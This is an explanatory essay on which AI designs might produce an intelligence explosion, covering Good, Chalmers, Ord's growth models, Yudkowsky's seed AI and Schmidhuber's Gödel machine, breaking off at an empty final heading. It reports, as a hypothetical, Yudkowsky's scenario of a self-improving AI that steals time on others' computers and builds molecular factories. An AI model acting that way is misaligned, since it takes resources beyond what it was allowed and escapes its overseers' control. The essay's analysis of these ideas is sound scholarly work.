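# What AI architecture could produce a technological singularity: the candidate designs and why they remain speculative

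## What a singularity would require of a machine, and what counts as its architecture

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technology forward too fast for people to predict or control. The usual account is that it could begin with an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, at an accelerating pace. Writers have described this process for more than sixty years, but most have not specified the machine's design. There is no accepted account of what it would consist of, how its parts would connect or how it would learn. The candidates range from an artificial neural network that a statistician imagined in the 1960s to the language models that AI companies now use in their own research.

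The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied it to technology in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made it popular. People have used it loosely ever since, and in *The Singularity* (2010) the philosopher David Chalmers separates three senses. In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers prefers a sense in between, in which a singularity is an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also use the two terms interchangeably, to mean a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. When Sam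 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way, he described a single exponential curve with no tipping point, which is closest to the loose sense.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) occurs when AI improves an AI system in a way that also makes the system better at making further improvements. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes RSI from self-modification and from more limited self-improvement. A computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection modifies itself without improving. A program that tunes its own settings does improve, but it uses a fixed method and the returns soon shrink. An RSI system "gets better at getting better". Yampolskiy gives the 'optimising compiler', a program that makes other programs run faster,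 as an example that fails this test. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, then stop changing after a few more. Adding memory chips also fails the test, since a system with more memory is no better at improving itself. Yampolskiy knew of no working RSI software in 2015.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He counts as RSI everything from AI that helps a little while people do nearly all the work to full automation, including cases where the gains die out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that some version of the loop already operates, citing AI companies' reports that AI speeds up their research. That is true in Ord's sense, but it does not establish RSI in Yampolskiy's sense.

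### Good's argument, and the version that Chalmers repaired

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form in a few sentences. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
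3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first step is a definition, so it cannot be false, but it doesn't show that any machine could meet it. Good separately guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no calculation for this figure. The second step is hard to dispute, although making a better machine takes materials, electricity and experiments as well as design.

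The argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. It does not obviously follow that a machine that designs better than people do can design something better than itself. Chalmers closes this gap for the first round by supposing that people designed the machine. The machine can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, and since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. Later rounds require a further assumption about how design ability grows with intelligence, which Good does not supply.

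Good's argument depends only on what the machine can do. It would apply equally to a device made of transistors, chemicals or something nobody has thought of, provided that the device outperformed people. Defining the machine this way is like defining a rocket as a vehicle that can reach orbit, which is clear but no help in building an engine. Good wrote that "no blueprint will be suggested". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess at the principles behind the machines it would design.

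Forty-five years later, Chalmers restated the argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each premise is conditional on the absence of "defeaters", which include wars, bans, a lack of interest, and anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

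Chalmers's middle premise requires no particular design, only that AI come from an *extendible method*, meaning one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. He notes that human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Writing a program by hand, training a learning system and evolving a population of programs all seem extendible to him, because engineers can keep improving the program, the learning algorithm or the selection procedure. The requirement therefore still allows many routes to AI, though it rules out some.

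Chalmers's last premise rests on an assumption that Good left out, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks this thesis is the most promising place to attack the argument. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. For example, if one generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, every generation improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

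In one reply, Chalmers points out that the thesis need hold only for some class of systems in which each member can build a better member of the same class, not for every possible machine. He suggests "a subset of architectures" as an example of such a class. In his formal statement, he calls the property that defines the class φ, and the search for the architecture of a singularity could be described as an attempt to say what φ is.

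### Four layers of an AI system

"Architecture" can mean at least four things, and people who say that an AI "improves itself" may have any of them in mind.

The narrowest is the **network**. An artificial neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Most large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are transformers, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, drawing more on the tokens that the network scores as relevant. A second operation then changes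 each vector separately. The network uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

A network with random weights produces gibberish. The **learning rule** is the procedure that changes the weights, and for LLMs it usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much recent training uses tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. In most products the weights then stay fixed, so conversations with the model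 do not change them.

A language model alone only turns text into more text. To do a job, it needs a **scaffold**, or harness, which is ordinary software that runs the commands the model writes, shows it the results, keeps notes for it and calls it again until the job ends. The same model can do far better in a good scaffold than in a poor one. Because a scaffold is code, it is also the part of the system that a language model can most easily rewrite.

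The widest layer is the **research process** that produces the next system, including the people, the AI systems that help them, the computers and the experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes this process as a cycle that runs from research questions and experiment design to testing and refining new systems. The cycle must include an evaluator, which is a way to judge whether a proposed change is an improvement. It may be a mathematical proof, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), an experiment or a person's judgement.

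A self-improvement loop can operate in any of these layers, and the layer determines what changes and how soon. A program that edits its own scaffold does not change the network beneath it. A company whose AI designs a better pretraining run gets a new network, but only once the run ends. Ord lists further loops in which AI improves chip designs or the machinery that makes the chips, and these depend on factories. Good's argument fits all of these loops equally well, which again shows how little it specifies.

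### A model of the feedback

Such a loop, once closed, need not run away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". It adds that better AI may not improve the research tasks that hold progress back, and that computing power, energy, data and the pace of experiments may limit the process. Working out when a loop runs away therefore requires assuming a growth law, usually one taken from economics.

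In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how researchers produce ideas, which Ord gives in this form:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and represents the "stepping on toes" effect. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles what they get done, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β is greater than 0 and represents "fishing out", the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If the amount of human research labour stays the same, that rate falls as A rises. On Jones's account, steady growth continued because better technology supported a larger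 population, which included more researchers.

AI changes the equation by changing who does the research. Suppose that AI systems can do the research as well as people can, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of research labour is then the computing power C multiplied by A, because a system twice as efficient does twice as much work on the same chips. Putting C · A in place of L gives

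growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Hold C constant, on the assumption that people build chips slowly compared with the rate at which software improves, and everything turns on whether λ is larger than β. The ratio r = λ/β expresses this in one number, the feedback strength. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, ideas get harder faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and growth slows. At exactly 1, growth is a steady exponential. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt. It passes 1 at the same point.)

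For example, if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, then r is about 1.33, and each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4, the third 9.1 and the fourth 7.9. These times form a geometric series, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 93 months, so A exceeds every finite value in less than eight years.

If λ stays at 0.8 and β rises to 1, r is 0.8. A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The first three take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months, and the tenth takes about 42. The two scenarios start with the same system and chips, and their first year or so is the same. They differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find. A measurement of r near 1 is therefore close to useless as a forecast. Ord makes this point about the whole family of models, because their behaviour is extremely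 sensitive near the border between accelerating and slowing growth, and the available measurements are rough.

Ord remarks that when A measures efficiency, the equation strictly describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, in which the world gets vastly more AI researchers of about the same quality. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the two kinds of improvement separately. It defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks that AI has already taken over. A design could become much more efficient with every round and still leave people with the tasks it cannot do. The simple model leaves out this possibility because it starts from AI that can already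 do all the research.

### Why generation time matters

In August 2026 Ord pointed out a flaw in the standard reading of this equation. The equation treats feedback as continuous, as though every tiny gain in A immediately helped produce the next. Actual feedback loops go in steps, because someone or something has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

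Once the steps are in the model, the result changes. If every round takes the same time, however short, then only a finite number of rounds can occur before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount. A cannot reach infinity by that date no matter how large the gains are. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum. Ord's theorem states that growth reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold together:

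- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains must add up to infinity, so that A has no ceiling.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity, because the times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 units, and only adds 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity, because its times add up to a finite number while its gains still add up to infinity. How quickly the rounds shorten therefore matters much more than the size of each gain.

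In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose that researchers who are themselves AI programs double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the new machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. The physical obstacle is that the new chips have to be manufactured, and doubling the designers' speed does not double the factories' speed.

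Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to the lithography machines that print today's chips might take decades, better pretraining takes months, and a change to a scaffold may take seconds. The faster loops also change less of the system. Ord expects that an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold around an unchanged model would improve somewhat and then stop. In the worked example above, the twentieth doubling of A would have to happen in about 26 days, after growth of some 500,000-fold. If a new training run still takes months by then, each run would have to produce several doublings, and the smooth curve would no longer describe the growth.

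Rapid progress is still possible. Ord guesses that in an explosion, growth would speed up while automation shortens the rounds, then settle into a much faster but steady exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally level off at some ceiling. He notes that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human progress into each year. The correction affects the strict sense of "singularity", which involves infinities, but not Chalmers's middle sense.

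In these equations, a machine's design affects whether growth runs away only through the feedback strength, r, and the generation time. Two systems with no components in common would follow the same curve if they had the same r and generation time, so nobody can infer a design from the curve. To name an architecture that would produce runaway growth, one would need a way to calculate r from a description of the machine, and neither Good nor Chalmers nor Ord offers one. Ord lists some ceilings that apply to particular designs. For example, even the best neural network might fall far short of what another kind of algorithm could do with the same computing power. He does not say where that ceiling lies, and it cannot be calculated from the equations.

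### What the human brain proves

The human brain is a physical object, so some arrangement of matter can produce a mind that does mathematics and designs computers. Chalmers builds two arguments on this. The first is that if the brain is a machine, and people can eventually simulate any machine closely enough, they can eventually simulate a brain, and the simulation will behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some critics reply that the brain does something no computer can. Roger Penrose, for example, argues that it uses quantum processes that no algorithm reproduces. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, because nothing in the idea of a singularity requires an ordinary computer.

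The existence of the human brain seems to rule out the claim that human-level machines are impossible in principle, and most proposals for a singularity need that much before they can begin. But the brain is no evidence that any architecture can improve itself in a runaway. People have used their intelligence to build better tools, schools and computers, but no generation has built its children a substantially better brain. Brains are made by biological reproduction, which Chalmers gives as his example of a method nobody can extend. Human-level intelligence could even be a local peak, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. Chalmers finds this implausible but does not rule it out.

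Brain emulation is the only route whose architecture is known to reach human-level intelligence, because it copies the brain. Engineers would scan a brain and simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves, without having to understand why it is intelligent. Good estimated the cost at a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per artificial neuron. Chalmers points out that, past a certain point, making an emulation more faithful does not make it more intelligent. To go further, engineers would have to run the emulation on faster hardware, run many copies together, modify it, or learn enough from it to design something else. Faster hardware and more copies would multiply research labour as the growth model assumes. Modifying the emulation or designing something else would require a further method of improving minds, which emulation does not provide.

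### Three questions for every proposal

Good's definition, Chalmers's φ and the r in the growth models each stand in for a design without describing one. Three questions help determine whether a given proposal supplies that design.

*Is it specified well enough to build?* A proposal may be a goal with no method, a mathematical construction that no real computer could run, a rough plan with its hardest part missing, or working code. Only working code allows measurement. A specification should also state which layer changes, because rewriting scaffolds and training new networks take different amounts of time per generation and probably have different limits.

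Yampolskiy's condition, represented by r in the growth model, is that a better version of a system must also be better at improving itself. A system that improves for fifty rounds has not met this condition if the first version, given the same time and computing power, would have found the same improvements. Testing for it requires comparing how well the two versions make improvements, not just showing that scores rise on some other task.

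*Have its gains held at larger scale and outside its own test?* Methods that help a small network sometimes do nothing for a large one. Other gains may appear only with a great deal of computing power, so a small experiment would understate them. Any improvement loop also favours whatever its evaluator rewards, so a system can raise its benchmark score by learning the benchmark's peculiarities. Ord points out that a measure can mislead even when the system hasn't exploited it. For example, if a system becomes perfectly reliable at a fixed set of tasks, the average time it works before making a mistake goes to infinity, even though its success rate on those tasks has only risen to 100%.

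## The first designs: Good's neural machine and Yudkowsky's seed AI

Good gave the intelligence explosion only a few sentences in his 1965 paper. Most of the paper is about the human brain, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to work in a similar way. He called the paper speculative, but he describes a machine in some detail, including how its parts might connect, how it would store memories and how people would teach it.

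### Good's neural machine

Good began by comparing computers with the brain. He expected computers to run perhaps a million times faster than neurons. But by his figures the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and they work in parallel far more than any computer of the time did. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating at once. He wasn't certain, because neurons are unreliable and much of the brain's activity may be redundancy that a machine with reliable parts wouldn't need.

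Connecting so many units would be difficult, so Good suggested linking them by radio. Each artificial neuron would contain a tiny short-range transmitter and receiver, and two neurons would be connected if their frequencies were close. The accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of the connection, so the network would learn by improving the tuning. It would also control an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system.

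To explain memory and meaning, Good adapted a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb. In Hebb's theory, a familiar word or idea corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons, spread across the cortex, that keep one another active for about half a second and suppress rival groups. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more tightly connected groups inside an assembly. When fatigue breaks up an assembly, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly fires next. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies.

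Good used the recitation of pi as an example. If the brain has one assembly for each digit, the current digit alone cannot determine the next, because a 4 is followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the memorised stretch, the last six digits determine the next one, as 415926 determines 5. The subassemblies left over from those six digits would carry the necessary information.

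Assemblies that only excited their neighbours would soon fill the whole cortex, so Good added a central regulator that damps activity when it is high and encourages it when it is low. In his learning rule, each connection has a small number of possible strengths. A connection that helps to activate or inhibit a neuron has a small chance of moving up a step, and one that goes unused for a while has a small chance of moving down. People would teach the machine by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child, and preferably through artificial senses and limbs. Good thought that most of the difficulty would lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape.

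Language played a large part in Good's design. It would let a teacher instruct the machine quickly and later let the machine teach the teacher. Good also suspected that natural language, or something like it, was essential to scientific imagination. He argued that linking meanings instead of sentences would save storage. If each idea can be expressed in a hundred sentences, recording a connection between two ideas would take 10,000 links between sentences but only one between meanings.

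He thought much of this could come from statistics. People can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" even if they have never seen the two words together, because they know that "bus" goes with "fare" and that ferries and buses are both vehicles. He suggested retrieving documents by calculating a list of numbers for every index term and document, then comparing the lists to judge relevance. Language models also represent words as lists of numbers, but they learn the numbers differently.

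Good measured the machine's value in units of John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world another writer had put at £100 billion or more. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, although "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, which was far less than his estimate for simulating a whole brain. He still concluded that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century and would lead to an intelligence explosion. He gave this as an opinion, without a calculation, and no such machine was built in that century.

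Good was also right about other features of today's leading AI systems. They are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, and language is central to them. He guessed, too, that size could partly make up for poor design. He wrote that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, and so might a much more carelessly designed one with ten trillion.

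But "a very large parallel neural network" describes an enormous range of machines, most of which would learn little. Good admitted that nobody knew which settings would make a network behave intelligently, and that designers could only guess which features of the brain to copy. His learning rule changes each connection according to that connection's own recent use, without calculating how a small change to it would affect the network's error. Modern training does this calculation for every connection's weight, then adjusts all the weights together. Without some such method, there is no efficient way to determine which of a network's billions of connections to change.

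The design is therefore a rough plan with its hardest part missing, and no results show whether it would work at any size. It also doesn't explain how the machine would improve machines. Good derived that ability from his definition of ultraintelligence. His only remark about self-improvement is that a machine unwilling to design its own replacement could gradually transform itself "by acquiring new equipment", which is close to Yampolskiy's example of adding memory chips.

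### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky's design called for the first machine to improve itself. Around 2000 he was working on what he called a seed AI, which his notice *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* defines as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". A seed AI would not have to surpass people when it was switched on. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he assumed that it would enhance itself until it could decide what to do next.

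In May 2000, Yudkowsky announced on a mailing list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He then expanded the design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, but his goals for building it were more modest. The first milestone in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was to get the parts working separately, and the second was to get them working together to produce a single thought. This thought would be "choreographed", meaning that the programmers would work out every step beforehand and set up the machinery to carry it out.

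The longest statement of the design is Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which Yudkowsky published as a book chapter in 2007. It divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below:

- **Code** is the program itself, the equivalent of the brain's neurons.
- **Sensory modalities** are systems for perception, such as vision. Yudkowsky thought that people also use them to form mental images, and that early AI researchers were wrong to assume that intelligence could do without them.
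- **Concepts** are the general ideas from which thoughts are made.
- **Thoughts** combine concepts.
- **Deliberation** links thoughts together to solve a problem.

Yudkowsky argued that no single level or principle explained intelligence. He blamed AI's earlier failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain everything. In his view, the mind is a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another. He thought neural networks were useful tools that could learn many kinds of task, but that they could not replace the whole system.

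To explain why he expects improvements to compound, Yudkowsky compares evolution with human design. Because evolution cannot plan, it keeps a new part only if the part helps immediately, so a complex organ has to develop step by step. He gives the example of an eye that needs five independent genes, each carried by 20% of the population, so that only one individual in 3,125 would have all five. A human designer can add five interdependent parts at once and leave room for a sixth.

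The second difference matters more. Most of the brain's complexity evolved before general intelligence existed, so intelligence didn't help build it. A seed AI would start with primitive versions of all the necessary parts, working together as a "complete but imbecilic mind". It would then use whatever intelligence it had to build the rest, and each improvement would make it better at making further ones.

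This addresses Yampolskiy's condition directly, which Good's machine did not. But an imbecilic mind might understand none of its own code, and the programmers would then have to do all the work until it became competent enough to help. The argument doesn't establish how competent that is, or whether the gains after that point would grow or shrink. In a mailing-list message of February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that building a seed AI would be 80% building general intelligence, 10% making it self-improving and 10% making it "Friendly", or safe for people. By that estimate, self-improvement, the feature that distinguished a seed AI from any other AI, was a small part of the work, and most of the rest was general intelligence, a problem that nobody had solved.

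Language models have since borne out one part of the idea, because they help write the software used to build their successors despite large gaps in their abilities. They fit the rest badly. Much of their ability came from training one generic kind of network on a great deal of text, which is closer to the approach Yudkowsky criticised than to a set of hand-designed mental organs. That ability is stored mostly in billions of learned weights, so a language model could read the whole program that runs it without finding out which weights to change. It can rewrite its scaffold or the code that trains the next network, but it can do both without understanding how its own mind works.

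### From a blueprint to a rate of return

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) set aside the design question and proposed to study "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms. Thirteen years after announcing a theory of general intelligence, he wrote that "we do not currently have a strong grasp" of the range of possible cognitive algorithms, or of how hard it would be to improve a general AI.

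He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. At k = 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. It went so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without those k would have been only 0.9946. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,150 generations in both cases, and the difference is the length of a generation, the quantity that Ord later found to be missing from the standard growth equation. (k is not the same as r. A constant k above 1 gives steady exponential growth, whereas r above 1 makes the growth rate itself rise.)

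Yudkowsky then sketches three outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic, because most hard problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain of ln(1,000), or about 6.908, then reinvesting that gain raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", AI contributes to a world economy that keeps growing exponentially, but at a faster rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year.

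The third outcome is the explosion, which Yudkowsky defends with evidence from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not seem to become exponentially harder. He also points out that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains. An AI could improve itself in this way, so its growth should be steeper than anything in economic history.

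That second point is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend past economic growth. The evolutionary evidence is weaker, since it concerns what was hard for natural selection, not what is hard for engineers, and Yudkowsky himself calls his short version "incredibly oversimplified". He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns so that they could check the curves against history and reject some of them. This clarified the disagreement but didn't provide a design for the AI. The explosion scenario still starts with an AI that gains intelligence by "rewriting its own software", among other means, and the seed AI papers were meant to explain how it would do that.

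### Why a single machine might not be enough

In Yudkowsky's scenario, one AI pulls ahead of everyone else. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall doubted that the first human-level machine could do this. He started from what AI researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief that a program could go on improving itself without limit. Every attempt had eventually stopped making progress. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest, appearing to work well before they stalled. Hall added that a machine able to build its equal might not be able to build its superior.

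Hall thought unlimited improvement was possible. His main evidence was the scientific community, which has no obvious ceiling on what it can learn. One scientist may get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking, but a community can try many ways of thinking and keep those that work. He concluded that runaway improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined.

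One weakness of the comparison is that science has kept up its exponential growth with the help of ever more researchers, as in Jones's model, so its record does not show what a community of fixed size could do. Copying an AI would be an easy way to add researchers, but identical copies might all get stuck on the same problems. Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming has become one of the things that language models do best, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay.

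Hall has also objected on economic grounds that a self-improving machine would do better to trade with the wider economy than to improve every part of itself. If an AI is excellent at writing software but mediocre at designing chips, an hour spent writing software to sell will buy it better chips than an hour spent designing them. The chip industry also keeps advancing, so a machine that tried to make everything itself would have to outpace thousands of specialised firms at once. Hanson's essay *Fund UberTool?* (2008), from a book-length debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, makes the related point that groups of tools that help to improve one another sometimes advance very quickly together, but these bursts usually end soon.

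One reply is that trade with people would be temporary. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that AIs might buy computers from people at first, but would eventually learn to make better ones and trade only among themselves. The argument assumes that AIs could absorb a whole industry's knowledge and equipment, and it gives no estimate of how long that would take.

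Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario suggests a stronger reply: an AI could trade with others and still undergo an intelligence explosion. His AI buys or steals time on other people's computers, then orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories. It needs the outside economy only until its own technology is better. If that worked, specialisation would have helped the AI pull ahead. But the AI would have to wait for its suppliers each time it bought something.

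## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only on proof

Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to rewrite its own source code, but he gave no exact rule for deciding whether a rewrite was an improvement. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a strict rule that the machine must prove a rewrite is an improvement before making it. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 used arithmetic to construct statements that refer to themselves.

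### How the machine works

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The solver does the machine's job, such as controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for useful changes to the machine's software, including the searcher itself.

The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements that it accepts without proof. The initial software contains six groups of them:

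- Hardware axioms specify how the machine's memory changes from one step to the next.
- Reward axioms specify what each action costs and which inputs count as reward or punishment.
- Environment axioms limit how the outside world can respond to the machine.
- Mathematical axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols.
- Initial-state axioms record what was in memory at the start, including the software's own code.
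- Utility axioms define the goal, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

Software can include a full description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. The standard trick is used in a program called a quine, which stores a template of its own code with a gap in it and fills the gap with the template itself. The quine can then print its entire code without storing a second copy.

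The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. These programs can add an axiom to a proof, apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, or record what is currently in the machine's memory. No instruction lets them add a line that doesn't follow. They can also propose a piece of new code, which Schmidhuber calls the *switchprog*. The searcher's goal is to prove a statement of this form about it:

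u(run the switchprog at time t) > u(carry on without it at time t)

Here u is the expected utility. If the searcher proves the statement before time t, the machine hands control to the switchprog, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher, the axioms and even the utility function. The machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one. It could also improve its hardware. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that proves it should spend ten years building faster computers.

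### What the optimality theorem covers

An ordinary search for improvements can get stuck by accepting a small gain that rules out a larger one. By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, this cannot happen to a Gödel machine whose axioms are consistent. Whenever such a machine rewrites itself, running the new code now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

The proof starts from the fact that the searcher keeps working if the machine does not run the switchprog. The right-hand side of the inequality therefore already accounts for every rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of them were better than switching now, the inequality would be false, and the searcher could not prove it from sound axioms.

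The theorem compares a rewrite only with what this searcher would otherwise do. It does not guarantee that the new code is the best possible program, that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the axioms describe the real world. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about, for example, what happens when a robot pulls a lever.

### A rewrite with a proof

Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof involves a lever. In a version with invented numbers, a machine runs for 1,000,000 steps. Its solver spends the first 600,000 steps on preparation, which earns no points, and then presses the lever once per step. According to the axioms, each press earns one point, no step can earn more than one point, and any rewrite takes at least ten steps, which earn nothing.

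The searcher considers a switchprog that would start at step 50,000 and take exactly ten steps to replace all the software with an instruction to keep pressing the lever. The proof goes as follows:

1. Switching at step 50,000 leaves 949,990 steps for pressing, so it earns 949,990 points.
2. Never switching, or switching only after the preparation ends, earns at most 400,000 points.
3. Switching later in the preparation means starting at least one step later and losing at least ten steps to the rewrite, so it earns at most 949,989 points.
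4. Switching at step 50,000 therefore earns more than any alternative.

The margin over the best conceivable alternative is only one point, but that is enough. The proof depends heavily on the axiom that no step can earn more than one point. If a second lever might earn two points, the third line of the proof fails, because the machine might do better to explore first.

This rewrite also deletes the proof searcher, since there is nothing left to improve. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments a machine gets the most reward by "becoming dumb". The theorem guarantees progress towards whatever goal the machine has. That goal may not require the machine to become better at improving itself, which was Yampolskiy's condition for RSI.

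### Why it has stayed on paper

Useful rewrites seldom have proofs. People use improvements without proof all the time. Engineers adopted the transformer, for example, because it did well in experiments. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that requiring proof is a minor limitation, since people cannot do much with an unprovable improvement either. Rice's theorem (1953) also shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as performing above some standard. Schmidhuber correctly replies that the machine needs to settle only particular cases and can ignore the rest. But a machine that ignored every change it couldn't prove useful would have missed most of the progress in modern AI.

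The search is also very slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, its share is 1 in 10^20. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes around 10^23 steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal up to a constant factor, which here is 10^20. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof using the slow one.

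Schmidhuber points out that the machine's axioms need not predict the world exactly, since they can describe a set of possible environments and leave the machine to reason about probabilities. But a broad set makes it hard to prove that any rewrite is better, and a narrow one may leave out the real world. Applying the method to a language model would require axioms that imply how well a network will write code after a certain kind of training, and nobody has such axioms.

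### The Löbian obstacle

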